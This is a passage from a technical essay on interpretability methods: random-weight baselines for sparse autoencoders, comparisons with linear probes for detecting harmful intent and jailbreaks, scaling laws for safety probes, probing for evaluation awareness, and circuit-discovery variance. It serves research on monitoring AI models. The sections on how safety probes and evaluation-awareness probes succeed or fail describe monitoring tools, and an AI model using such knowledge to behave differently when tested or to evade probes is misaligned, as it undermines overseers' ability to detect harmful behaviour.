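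For a single concept, the team should repeat the whole search on the random-weight model. If it picked B's flattery feature as the best of 100,000, it should also pick the best of 100,000 from the randomised B. A feature for the word "brilliant" might separate flattering replies from neutral ones fairly well, and it would exist in both the trained and randomised versions of B. In the chess model, the best SAE feature for whether the player can give check was almost as good with random weights.

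A high random baseline shows that the score can't distinguish features produced by training from those an SAE finds in a random network. It doesn't prove that B's features are artefacts. The trained model may use features for single words, and Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE on a random network could be correctly describing that network's simple computation.

### When a probe finds what the SAE missed

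Linear probes on OthelloGPT found facts about the board that the SAE had missed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two tools on a task that matters for safety, detecting harmful intent in user requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

Their training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals, and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as counting its words. The hardest test used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were absent from the probes' training data. The training set had 4,046 examples, and this shifted test set had 3,850.

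A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the shifted test. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted test. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

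They then tested whether the SAEs' training text explained their gap to the linear probe. The original SAEs came from Gemma Scope and weren't trained on any conversations written by the model. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data alone did about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the data made no significant difference.

Smith and colleagues don't report varying the dictionary size, so a larger dictionary might have closed more of the gap. *SAEBench* makes this less likely, though it used other tasks and a smaller model. In its tests on Gemma-2-2B, probing accuracy varied little between dictionaries with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 entries.

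They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations instead of on a few features. This measures what the SAE discards, without requiring any single feature to match the concept. The probe scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on new examples of the same kind, and 0.048 lower on the shifted test. Fine-tuning on chat data reduced the loss on the shifted test to 0.039. A team that tested only on examples of the same kind would have concluded that the SAE preserved everything relevant.

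### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Measuring how often probes beat SAEs requires many tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, using Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of the tasks are hard, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

They measured how much SAEs add to ordinary methods. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with probes on 16 or 128 SAE features among the options, and took the change in test score as the benefit of SAEs.

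Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for SAE probes under ordinary conditions, which they had expected because SAEs lose information. They therefore made the task harder in ways that should favour a probe with few meaningful inputs. They used as few as two training examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half the labels, and tested on data from a different source. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and newer SAE designs showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones.

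Several early results had looked better for SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels report that SAE probes seemed to win on some datasets with noisy labels. The wins disappeared once Kantamneni and Engels chose methods by validation score instead of test score. In another experiment, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token of a text and on 19.6% when they used every token, but the rival methods still used only the last token. Against a probe that also combined information from all tokens, the SAE probes won on 8.7%. A replication has the same weakness if the team improves the SAE on model B but still compares it with the simplest available probe.

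SAEs were more useful for finding mistakes in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best features for detecting harmless requests was responding to question marks, which worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this pattern and others before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar problems, including sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical, but they could also find them with ordinary probes.

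### What the probe comparisons count against

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. In his view, even a perfect SAE with a clean feature for every concept in the model might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. If depending on a few sensible concepts doesn't help classifiers generalise, the result shows the limits of interpretability in general for this task and is only weak evidence about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use.

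Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that a complete and clean decomposition should have done better. A slightly lower score would not have worried him, but he thought a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. He added that this experiment was only one of many results that made him lose confidence in SAEs, including failures at unlearning and at other difficult probing tasks.

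Smith and colleagues suspect a combination of several explanations. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to detect it. The SAE may represent the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. Or its features for misleading patterns may be as good as its features for the real ones, so training a sparse probe would not favor the real ones.

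Marks is right that we can't tell from the sparse probes' failure whether the SAE is bad or the concept has many parts. But his objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructed activations, because a perfect SAE would reconstruct the activations exactly, and those probes would do as well as probes on the originals. The loss of 0.048 on the shifted test is therefore a fault of the SAE, whether or not harmful intent has many parts. We don't know how much of the sparse probes' failure this fault explains.

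A commenter raised a similar objection to the 113-dataset study and added that the study used the same layer for every task. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, an ordinary probe can still combine many weakly related directions, while a probe on a few SAE features can't. The person who replied agreed that this favours ordinary probes somewhat but doubted that it would change much.

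Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. If so, an auditor who already knows to look for flattery should start with a probe. But an auditor who searches for unknown concepts with an SAE and finds nothing can't check that result with a probe, because a probe needs a known concept.

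### When the same null appears on several models

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so a peculiarity of Gemma-2-9B probably didn't cause the null result. The replication doesn't show that SAEs caused it, because any weakness in the datasets or in how the study selects features would recur on every model. To rule out such a weakness, a team would need a positive control on each model, such as a concept for which the SAE is known to have a good feature.

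A null result of this kind also measures what the tool adds to a baseline rather than what it can detect. In the harmful-intent experiment, the linear probe scored above 0.999, so no SAE could have measurably improved on it. If the baseline is equally strong on five models, all five will give the same null result, even if the SAE detects harmful intent well on some and badly on others. To compare the models, the team needs the SAE's own score on each one.

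A positive result may fail to repeat on another model mainly because the models differ. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better than other designs at removing unwanted cues on Gemma-2-2B, but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model, which probably represents concepts such as professions less robustly. A test that relies on such concepts may have little to measure in Pythia-160M.

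### When the description is wrong

Many SAE scores depend on a language model that describes the features, and it can describe a clean feature badly. Heap and colleagues give examples from versions of Pythia-6.9B with random weights. In its strongest examples, one feature always activates on the fragment "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov", but the language model described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Another feature activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but its description is about people or entities with authority over something. Both features seem to follow a simple rule that is absent from their descriptions, so a low score for either would be due to the bad description.

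A describing model's failure could look like a difference between subject models. Two models that split text into tokens differently might have equally clean features, but the describing model may do worse on model B if B's features respond to more word fragments. To check, the team can rewrite the descriptions for a sample of B's low-scoring features, by hand or with another language model, and score them again. If the scores recover, the SAE and model B were both fine. A feature with low entropy and a poor description is a good place to start, because its rule should be easy to state.

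The way researchers average description scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which most features respond to particular word pairs and a small remainder reconstruct everything else in a way nobody can interpret. Its average score would be excellent, although the uninterpretable features do most of the work. They therefore recommend weighting each feature's score $s_i$ by how often it is active, $f_i$:

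$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the plain average showed no clear pattern across SAE designs and sparsity levels. The weighted average fell for nearly all the SAEs as the number of active entries rose. If model B's SAE has more features that are active on a large share of tokens than model A's does, the plain average could show a successful transfer while the weighted average shows a decline.

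## Probes across model sizes: number of labels or missing information

The preceding comparisons used linear probes to check SAEs, but a probe can itself work on one model and fail on another. There are four main explanations:

- The probe had too few labels. Its score then keeps rising as researchers add more.
- Researchers read the wrong layer or token position. The remedy is to try every layer and several positions on each model, because at some positions even a sound test has no power.
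- The model encodes the concept nonlinearly. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two directions is active. The four possible cases form a square, with each class at opposite corners. No straight boundary gets more than three corners right, and both classes have the same mean, so a probe based on the difference between the means finds nothing. A small nonlinear probe can solve the task.
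- The model doesn't hold the information. This conclusion is reasonable only once researchers have made the other three unlikely.

Researchers should also refit the probe on each model. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7B model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted during training fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

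### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can also succeed because of its own training rather than anything the model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations still determine the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough labels.

They tested for this on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

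| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe memorised most of the control task, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, because memorising every word takes more examples than learning general rules.

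Comparing representations by selectivity can reverse their ranking by probe accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Two models could differ in the same way, and the one with the higher probe accuracy might only preserve word identity better.

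*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language, because it gives "love" one fixed tag although the word can be a noun or a verb. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead scored probes by how compactly they can encode the labels, which also penalises a probe for needing many examples. Researchers still use control labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports selectivity against labels shuffled within each position, to check that its probes detect more than a state's position in the chain of reasoning.

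### A law for probe error

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (October 2026) measured how much of a probe's error comes from a shortage of labels. They used 20 base models from five families, with 32 to one million labels per probe. They wrote six datasets, covering true and false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in data that an agent reads). The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, one statement correctly names the armed service someone joined, and its pair names a different service.

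The pairs are meant to prevent a probe from succeeding on vocabulary alone. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier whose only input was which words and word pairs occurred had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, so the pairs are their main protection against this problem.

They define probe error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, which is 0.5 at chance. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe with $D$ labels, they fitted

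$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$E(N)$ is the error floor, or equivalently the ceiling on AUROC, that a probe approaches as labels increase. The fraction is how much of the gap between chance and that floor remains. It is 1 with no labels and one half when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$. This form fits a probe that reads every layer at every token. For a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token, error falls more gradually, so Wu and Wei raise both $B$ and $D\sqrt{N}$ to a power below 1.

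The constants differ greatly between families. The table gives those for the all-layer probe on true and false statements.

| Family | $\alpha$ | Floor multiplied by, per doubling of size | $B$ | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 3,427 | 1,200 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 404 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 1,252 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 1,449 | 510 |
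| OLMo-3 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 2,848 | 1,000 |

The values of $\alpha$ and $B$ also differ between tasks. On Qwen2.5, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.162 for policy violations to 0.412 for harmful requests, and $B$ ranges from 111 for prompt injections to 3,427 for true statements. Across all 30 combinations of task and model family, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.04 to 0.63, so the floor always falls as model size increases, though sometimes only slightly.

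### What a comparison at equal label counts measures

Labels and model size affect the remaining fraction only through $D\sqrt{N}$. So $D$ labels on a model of $N$ parameters go as far as $D\sqrt{N/N'}$ labels on a model of $N'$ parameters. For example, 1,000 labels on a 32B model correspond to $1{,}000 \times \sqrt{32/8} = 2{,}000$ on an 8B model. With the Qwen2.5 constants for true statements, the law gives these errors:

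| Labels | 8B model | 32B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on each | 0.316 | 0.232 | 0.084 |
| 2,000 on 8B, 1,000 on 32B | 0.247 | 0.232 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.094 | 0.070 | 0.024 |

At equal label counts, the gap in error between the models is 3.5 times the gap between their floors. A team with 1,000 labels for each model would mostly be measuring a shortage of labels on the smaller one. The distortion can be larger between model families. With 1,000 labels, the law gives errors of 0.32 for an 8B Qwen2.5 model and 0.11 for an 8B Qwen3.5 model, but their floors are 0.094 and 0.057. Only the floors show how well a probe of this kind can ever do on each model.

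The square root is a rough average. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of $N$ vary, it was 0.51 for Qwen2.5, 0.11 for Ministral-3 and 0.64 for Qwen3.5. Across that range, 1,000 labels on a 32B model would be equivalent to about 1,200 to 2,400 on an 8B one. For the last-token probe, the exponents run from 0.50 to 1.48, which gives 2,000 to 7,800. Individual models also depart from the trend. Qwen2.5-32B needed 1,356 labels to get halfway to its floor, while the 14B model needed 846. The rule is accurate enough to show that equal label counts are unfair, but a team that wants a fair comparison should measure both learning curves.

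### What the floor depends on

The error floor depends on the probe as well as the model. With a million labels on true statements, the all-layer probe's error was 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.056 on the 72B model. The last-token probe's error was about 0.08 higher on the smallest model but almost the same on the largest, so it made the difference between them look much bigger.

The choice of layer has a similar effect. In every Qwen2.5 model, the best layer for the last-token probe was between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. Reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5B model but only 0.018 on the 72B model. The best choice of tokens depended on the number of labels. The last token worked best with 100 labels, but a learned weighting of the last 64 tokens did better with 10,000.

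A nonlinear encoding doesn't seem to explain the remaining error on this task. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP with 256 hidden units lowered AUROC by an average of 0.001 across 13 models.

The best evidence that the floor can reflect a real difference comes from checkpoints of a single model. Wu and Wei trained the last-token probe on a million labels at several checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Its error was 0.286 at the 10,000-step checkpoint and 0.111 on the released model. The architecture, parameter count and label budget were the same, so the model's training must have made truth easier to read. That doesn't prove the early checkpoint lacked the information altogether.

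### Grammaticality on 25 models

Li and Kim (2026) tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Their probe's direction is the mean activation on grammatical sentences minus the mean on ungrammatical ones. They fitted it on 1,600 example sentences from linguistics and tested it on 67 datasets, each covering a different grammatical contrast. A probe succeeded on a dataset if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Success rates ranged from 13.4% of datasets for Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

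Li and Kim ruled out one confound, that the probes were just detecting probable text. When they fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points on any model.

But they didn't vary the number of sentences, and they read only the final layer. If the square-root rule held for this probe and for models much smaller than those Wu and Wei tested, 1,600 labels on a 14B model would correspond to about 50,000 on a 14M one. Reading only the final layer may also put small models at a disadvantage, as it did on Qwen2.5.

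The small models' own behaviour is another reason for doubt. We can compare the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical twin. On some small models, the grammatical sentence had the higher probability up to 13.4 points more often than the probe picked it, while on some large models the probe did better. Probabilities reflect more than grammar, but the small models may well distinguish sentences that the probe can't. The trend with size accurately describes this probe's scores, but whether small models represent grammaticality less well remains undecided.

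### In-context state in Pythia

The evidence for a real difference is stronger in Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of Pythia models. Each prompt pairs six names with six tasks, adds some distracting text and then asks for one name's task. Probes are used to predict that task from the middle layer's activations at the last token. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. On the fully trained 160M and 410M models, the probes were at or barely above that level, while on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models they reached 65% to 71%.

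The pairings are random in every prompt, so a probe can't succeed by memorising which task goes with a name. A poor choice of layer is also unlikely to explain the low accuracy on the 410M model. In a related experiment that chose the layer using validation data, probe accuracy on that model stayed between 5.8% and 15.0% throughout the model's training.

Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't vary the number of labels, so they haven't ruled out a shortage of labels. But the square-root rule would require only about 1.6 times as many labels on a 410M model as on a 1B one. That difference is unlikely to reduce 65% to chance, unless this task follows a very different rule. Most likely, the smaller models don't form a linearly readable record of the pairing. A nonlinear probe with several times the labels would be a good test of whether they record it at all.

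### Evaluation awareness in several families

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models more clearly represent that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) examined 15 models from the Gemma-3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. They computed a direction from 203 contrasting prompts and used it to separate 400 other prompts into tests and ordinary use. They found that the scores at each model's best layer rose with model size as a power law.

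*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on 11 models, including the Qwen models that the first study had excluded over possible contamination. The table gives the results for two families. The last column shows how often the model itself answered correctly when asked directly.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
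|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |

Neither study varied the number of prompts. If larger models need fewer labels, using the same 203 prompts for every model favours the larger ones and could exaggerate the rise that Chaudhary and colleagues found. This effect can't easily explain the fall in Gemma 2. Larger Gemma 2 models also gave worse answers when asked directly, which requires no labels, so the Gemma 2 models probably differ in how they handle these 400 prompts.

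That doesn't mean they differ in evaluation awareness. On Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer was the first of 48. Manek reads activations before each layer's attention block, so at the first layer a token's activation is only its embedding. The probe direction comes from answer tokens such as "A" and "B", so at this layer it can reflect little more than the difference between those letters' embeddings. The probe still separated tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.754, presumably because the two sets of prompts use different words.

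*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) also found that such probes stop generalising when researchers put one kind of prompt in another's format. Chaudhary and colleagues got a substantially higher score on GPT-OSS-20B with its default chat template than with two alternatives. So it is still unclear whether evaluation awareness grows with size, and the conflicting results may largely reflect which surface cues each model's activations preserve.

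### Problem difficulty and spam

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, searched more thoroughly for the right place to probe. They probed 60 models for problem difficulty at every layer and every token after the end of the question. The best position was always among the last five tokens for programming problems, but was up to 16 tokens from the end for mathematics.

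The gap to a perfect rank correlation shrank only slowly with model size, with exponents of 0.066 for programming, 0.045 for competition mathematics and 0.020 for school mathematics. Size explained little of the variation for school mathematics ($R^2 = 0.12$), where the difficulty ratings came from language models' results rather than people's. The search over layers and positions makes a bad choice of either an unlikely cause of the differences between models. However, every probe used the same 500 questions per task, so the exponents may reflect changes in the representation, differences in how many labels each model needs, or both.

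Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) did vary the number of labels in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails in Qwen3 models, using many normal emails and different numbers of spam examples. Larger models mostly needed fewer spam examples, especially when there were ten or fewer, which fits the direction of Wu and Wei's law.

Tyagi and Heimersheim found exceptions to the trend when they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B generalised better than those on Qwen3-4B. A shortage of labels is an unlikely cause, since it should have hurt the smaller model more. But Tyagi and Heimersheim read only one layer per model, layer 15 in the 1.7B model and layer 18 in the 4B model, and didn't check whether another layer would generalise better. The 4B model may represent spam in a way that is more specific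 to emails, or layer 18 may be a poor choice. Running the text-message test on every layer of both models would help decide between these explanations.

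## Circuits: variation from the search procedure and variation between models

Two teams can search the same model for the same circuit and find different connections. A difference between the circuits found in two models therefore means little until we know how much the results vary between searches of one model.

### Searching for the indirect-object circuit

The usual test case is indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Paul finished lunch, Paul handed the bill to", the model should continue with "Anna". The circuit search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The search has four steps, and researchers must make choices at each.

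1. **Prompts.** Each clean prompt needs a corrupted partner. It might read "Anna handed the bill to", which makes "Paul" the right answer, or it might contain three unrelated names. Researchers also choose the sentence templates and how many prompts to use.
2. **Edge scores.** Edge attribution patching uses the gradient at a single point. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Another method, ACDC, tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. The output measure can be the logit difference (the gap between the model's scores for the two names) or the KL divergence, which compares the full predictions.
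3. **Size.** Researchers keep a fixed number of top edges, or set a threshold that determines the number.
4. **Faithfulness.** The values that replace everything outside the circuit can be zeros, averages or activations from the corrupted prompt.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compute faithfulness as

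$$F = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where $y$ is the output measure, usually the logit difference. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model on the corrupted prompt. The denominator is the full model's own response to the change of prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the worst scores on individual prompts tend to occur where this response is small, and don't indicate a defective circuit. A model that performs the task only weakly could therefore get erratic scores even if its circuit is sound.

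### Fresh prompts and new wording

The simplest check is to repeat the search on new prompts of the same kind and compute the overlap, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that gradient-based edge scores vary widely between inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between circuits found with ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models. It was 0.80 in the 70M model but 0.39 in the 1.4B model. Yet each circuit did almost exactly as well on the other runs' test prompts as on its own.

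Some of this variation comes from how a method scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path from corrupted to clean input. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that point:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\quad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

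Here $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ of $K$ steps and $g^k$ is the gradient at that point. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. Its change contributed 2 to the output. CEAP scores the activation 2, and EAP-IG scores it 1.

To compare the methods, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for circuits on each. They used three tasks and four models, up to Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were similarly faithful. So some of the variation that looks like instability in the model comes from noise in the score.

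Wording still affects the circuits found with CEAP. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over many prompts therefore depends on the mix of templates. If a team rewrites its prompts to suit a second model's chat format, the new wording alone could change the circuit.

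### Changing every setting on one model

Mahale varied seven choices involved in finding a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, taking each option from a published implementation. This gave 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

That figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. The circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.1%. Such pairs make up about 18% of all pairs.

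Mahale made a broader, more informative comparison by recording whether each circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Of the circuits, 48% were mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers, and two randomly chosen circuits fell in different categories 57% of the time. Two circuits of equal size still did so 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. If one team reports an early-layer circuit in model A and another reports a late-layer circuit in model B, their settings could easily explain the difference.

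Holding one setting constant doesn't solve the problem. Mahale also combined the layer with a size class to form the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. Two circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. Holding the output measure constant helped most, reducing this to 59%. Holding the sample of prompts constant instead reduced it by only 0.1 percentage points. The grid probably overstates the risk for a careful replication, because it gives every combination of settings equal weight, while a replication would copy most of the original settings.

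### Two working circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that there often isn't one true circuit for a task. If so, the variation between these searches is not just noise around one correct answer. The team trained an on-off switch for each edge of GPT-2, rewarding subgraphs that perform the task with everything else set to zero. On later runs, they added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier result.

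For the indirect-object task, this produced subgraphs of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that were both 100% accurate. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and accuracy was at least 91%. The penalty wasn't needed to get different subgraphs. Twenty runs that differed only in their random start averaged 99.95% accuracy on the indirect-object task, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

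This is good evidence that a faithful circuit need not be unique, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 contains twenty separate mechanisms, because even a small overlap can include the edges that matter most. Chen and colleagues found a path of just three edges, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, that was 86.7% accurate alone. Removing those edges from the larger subgraphs lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When the search excluded the three edges from the start, it found no subgraph above 80% accuracy for the whole task, though it did find sparse working subgraphs when the prompts were split by the order of the names.

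The switches may also build something that the full model doesn't use, much as a flexible probe can learn a task from its labels. The three-edge path gives some reason to suspect this. If the full model depended on a signal passing through all three edges in turn, removing any one of them should break it, but doing so left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges evidently do something in the full model besides carrying one signal along that path.

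The training objective also affects how much circuits differ. With another edge-pruning method, the lowest overlap between runs was 0.34 when the objective was to match GPT-2's full predictions, and 0.06 when it was only to pick the right one of two names. More than one set of edges can produce the right name, but fewer can reproduce the full predictions.

### A circuit for one task or for any task

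High overlap can also mislead, since circuits may look alike for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. It used EAP-IG and a second scoring method, RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. With whole heads and MLPs as the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

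Switching off another task's EAP-IG circuit also hurt performance on a task nearly as much as switching off its own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points. These circuits consist largely of MLPs that many tasks need. If models A and B both seem to use early MLPs for the indirect-object task, a team should check whether both models also use them for addition before calling this a shared mechanism.

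Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole components, but less consistent across prompts. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. A team could therefore get high or low agreement between models just by choosing the unit.

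### Different edges, same function

The Pythia copying study tests whether circuits with different edges also work differently. The model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must supply the next word. Bayat Makou and colleagues built four versions of the task from words of different frequency, plus a control version with a natural mix, and ran ACDC three times on each. They compared circuits for different inputs within each model.

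To test whether the differences matter, they started with the edges common to all five versions, then added the edges found for only one version and measured how much accuracy improved. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other versions divided by the gain on the version the added edges came from. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gain on the other versions was 0.733 and the gain on the original version was 0.756, so transfer efficiency was 97.0%.

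| Model | Edges in the model's graph | Overlap of repeated runs | Circuit edges common to all versions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.80 | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.59 | 50.7% | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.45 | 36.4% | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.48 | 38.9% | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.39 | 27.2% | 97.0% |

The larger models seem to have more specialised circuits when judged by their edges but not when judged by function, because edges found only for rare words help almost as much with common ones.

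Redundancy can make two circuits overlap little even when they do the same thing. Imagine a task with ten points where either of two edges is enough. ACDC tests one edge of a pair, finds that removing it changes little, and drops it. The other edge is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Small differences in the prompts can determine which edge ACDC removes. Two searches would agree on about five of the ten points, so their circuits would share 5 of 15 edges, an overlap of 0.33.

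The trends with model size warrant some caution. Pythia-70M copies correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, which may explain its low transfer efficiency, and the other four models differ by less than five points. The falling share of common edges may depend more on the number of available edges than on the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but a smaller graph, and its share is slightly higher.

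A coarser evaluation hides the differences between circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. When applied to the edges common to all versions, this raised accuracy by 0.22 in Pythia-70M and by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, from about 0.12 in the latter. A researcher who used the coarse method would conclude that a small common circuit explains the largest model almost completely, even though much of the score would come from connections that the search had rejected.

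Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their test can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −5.6%.

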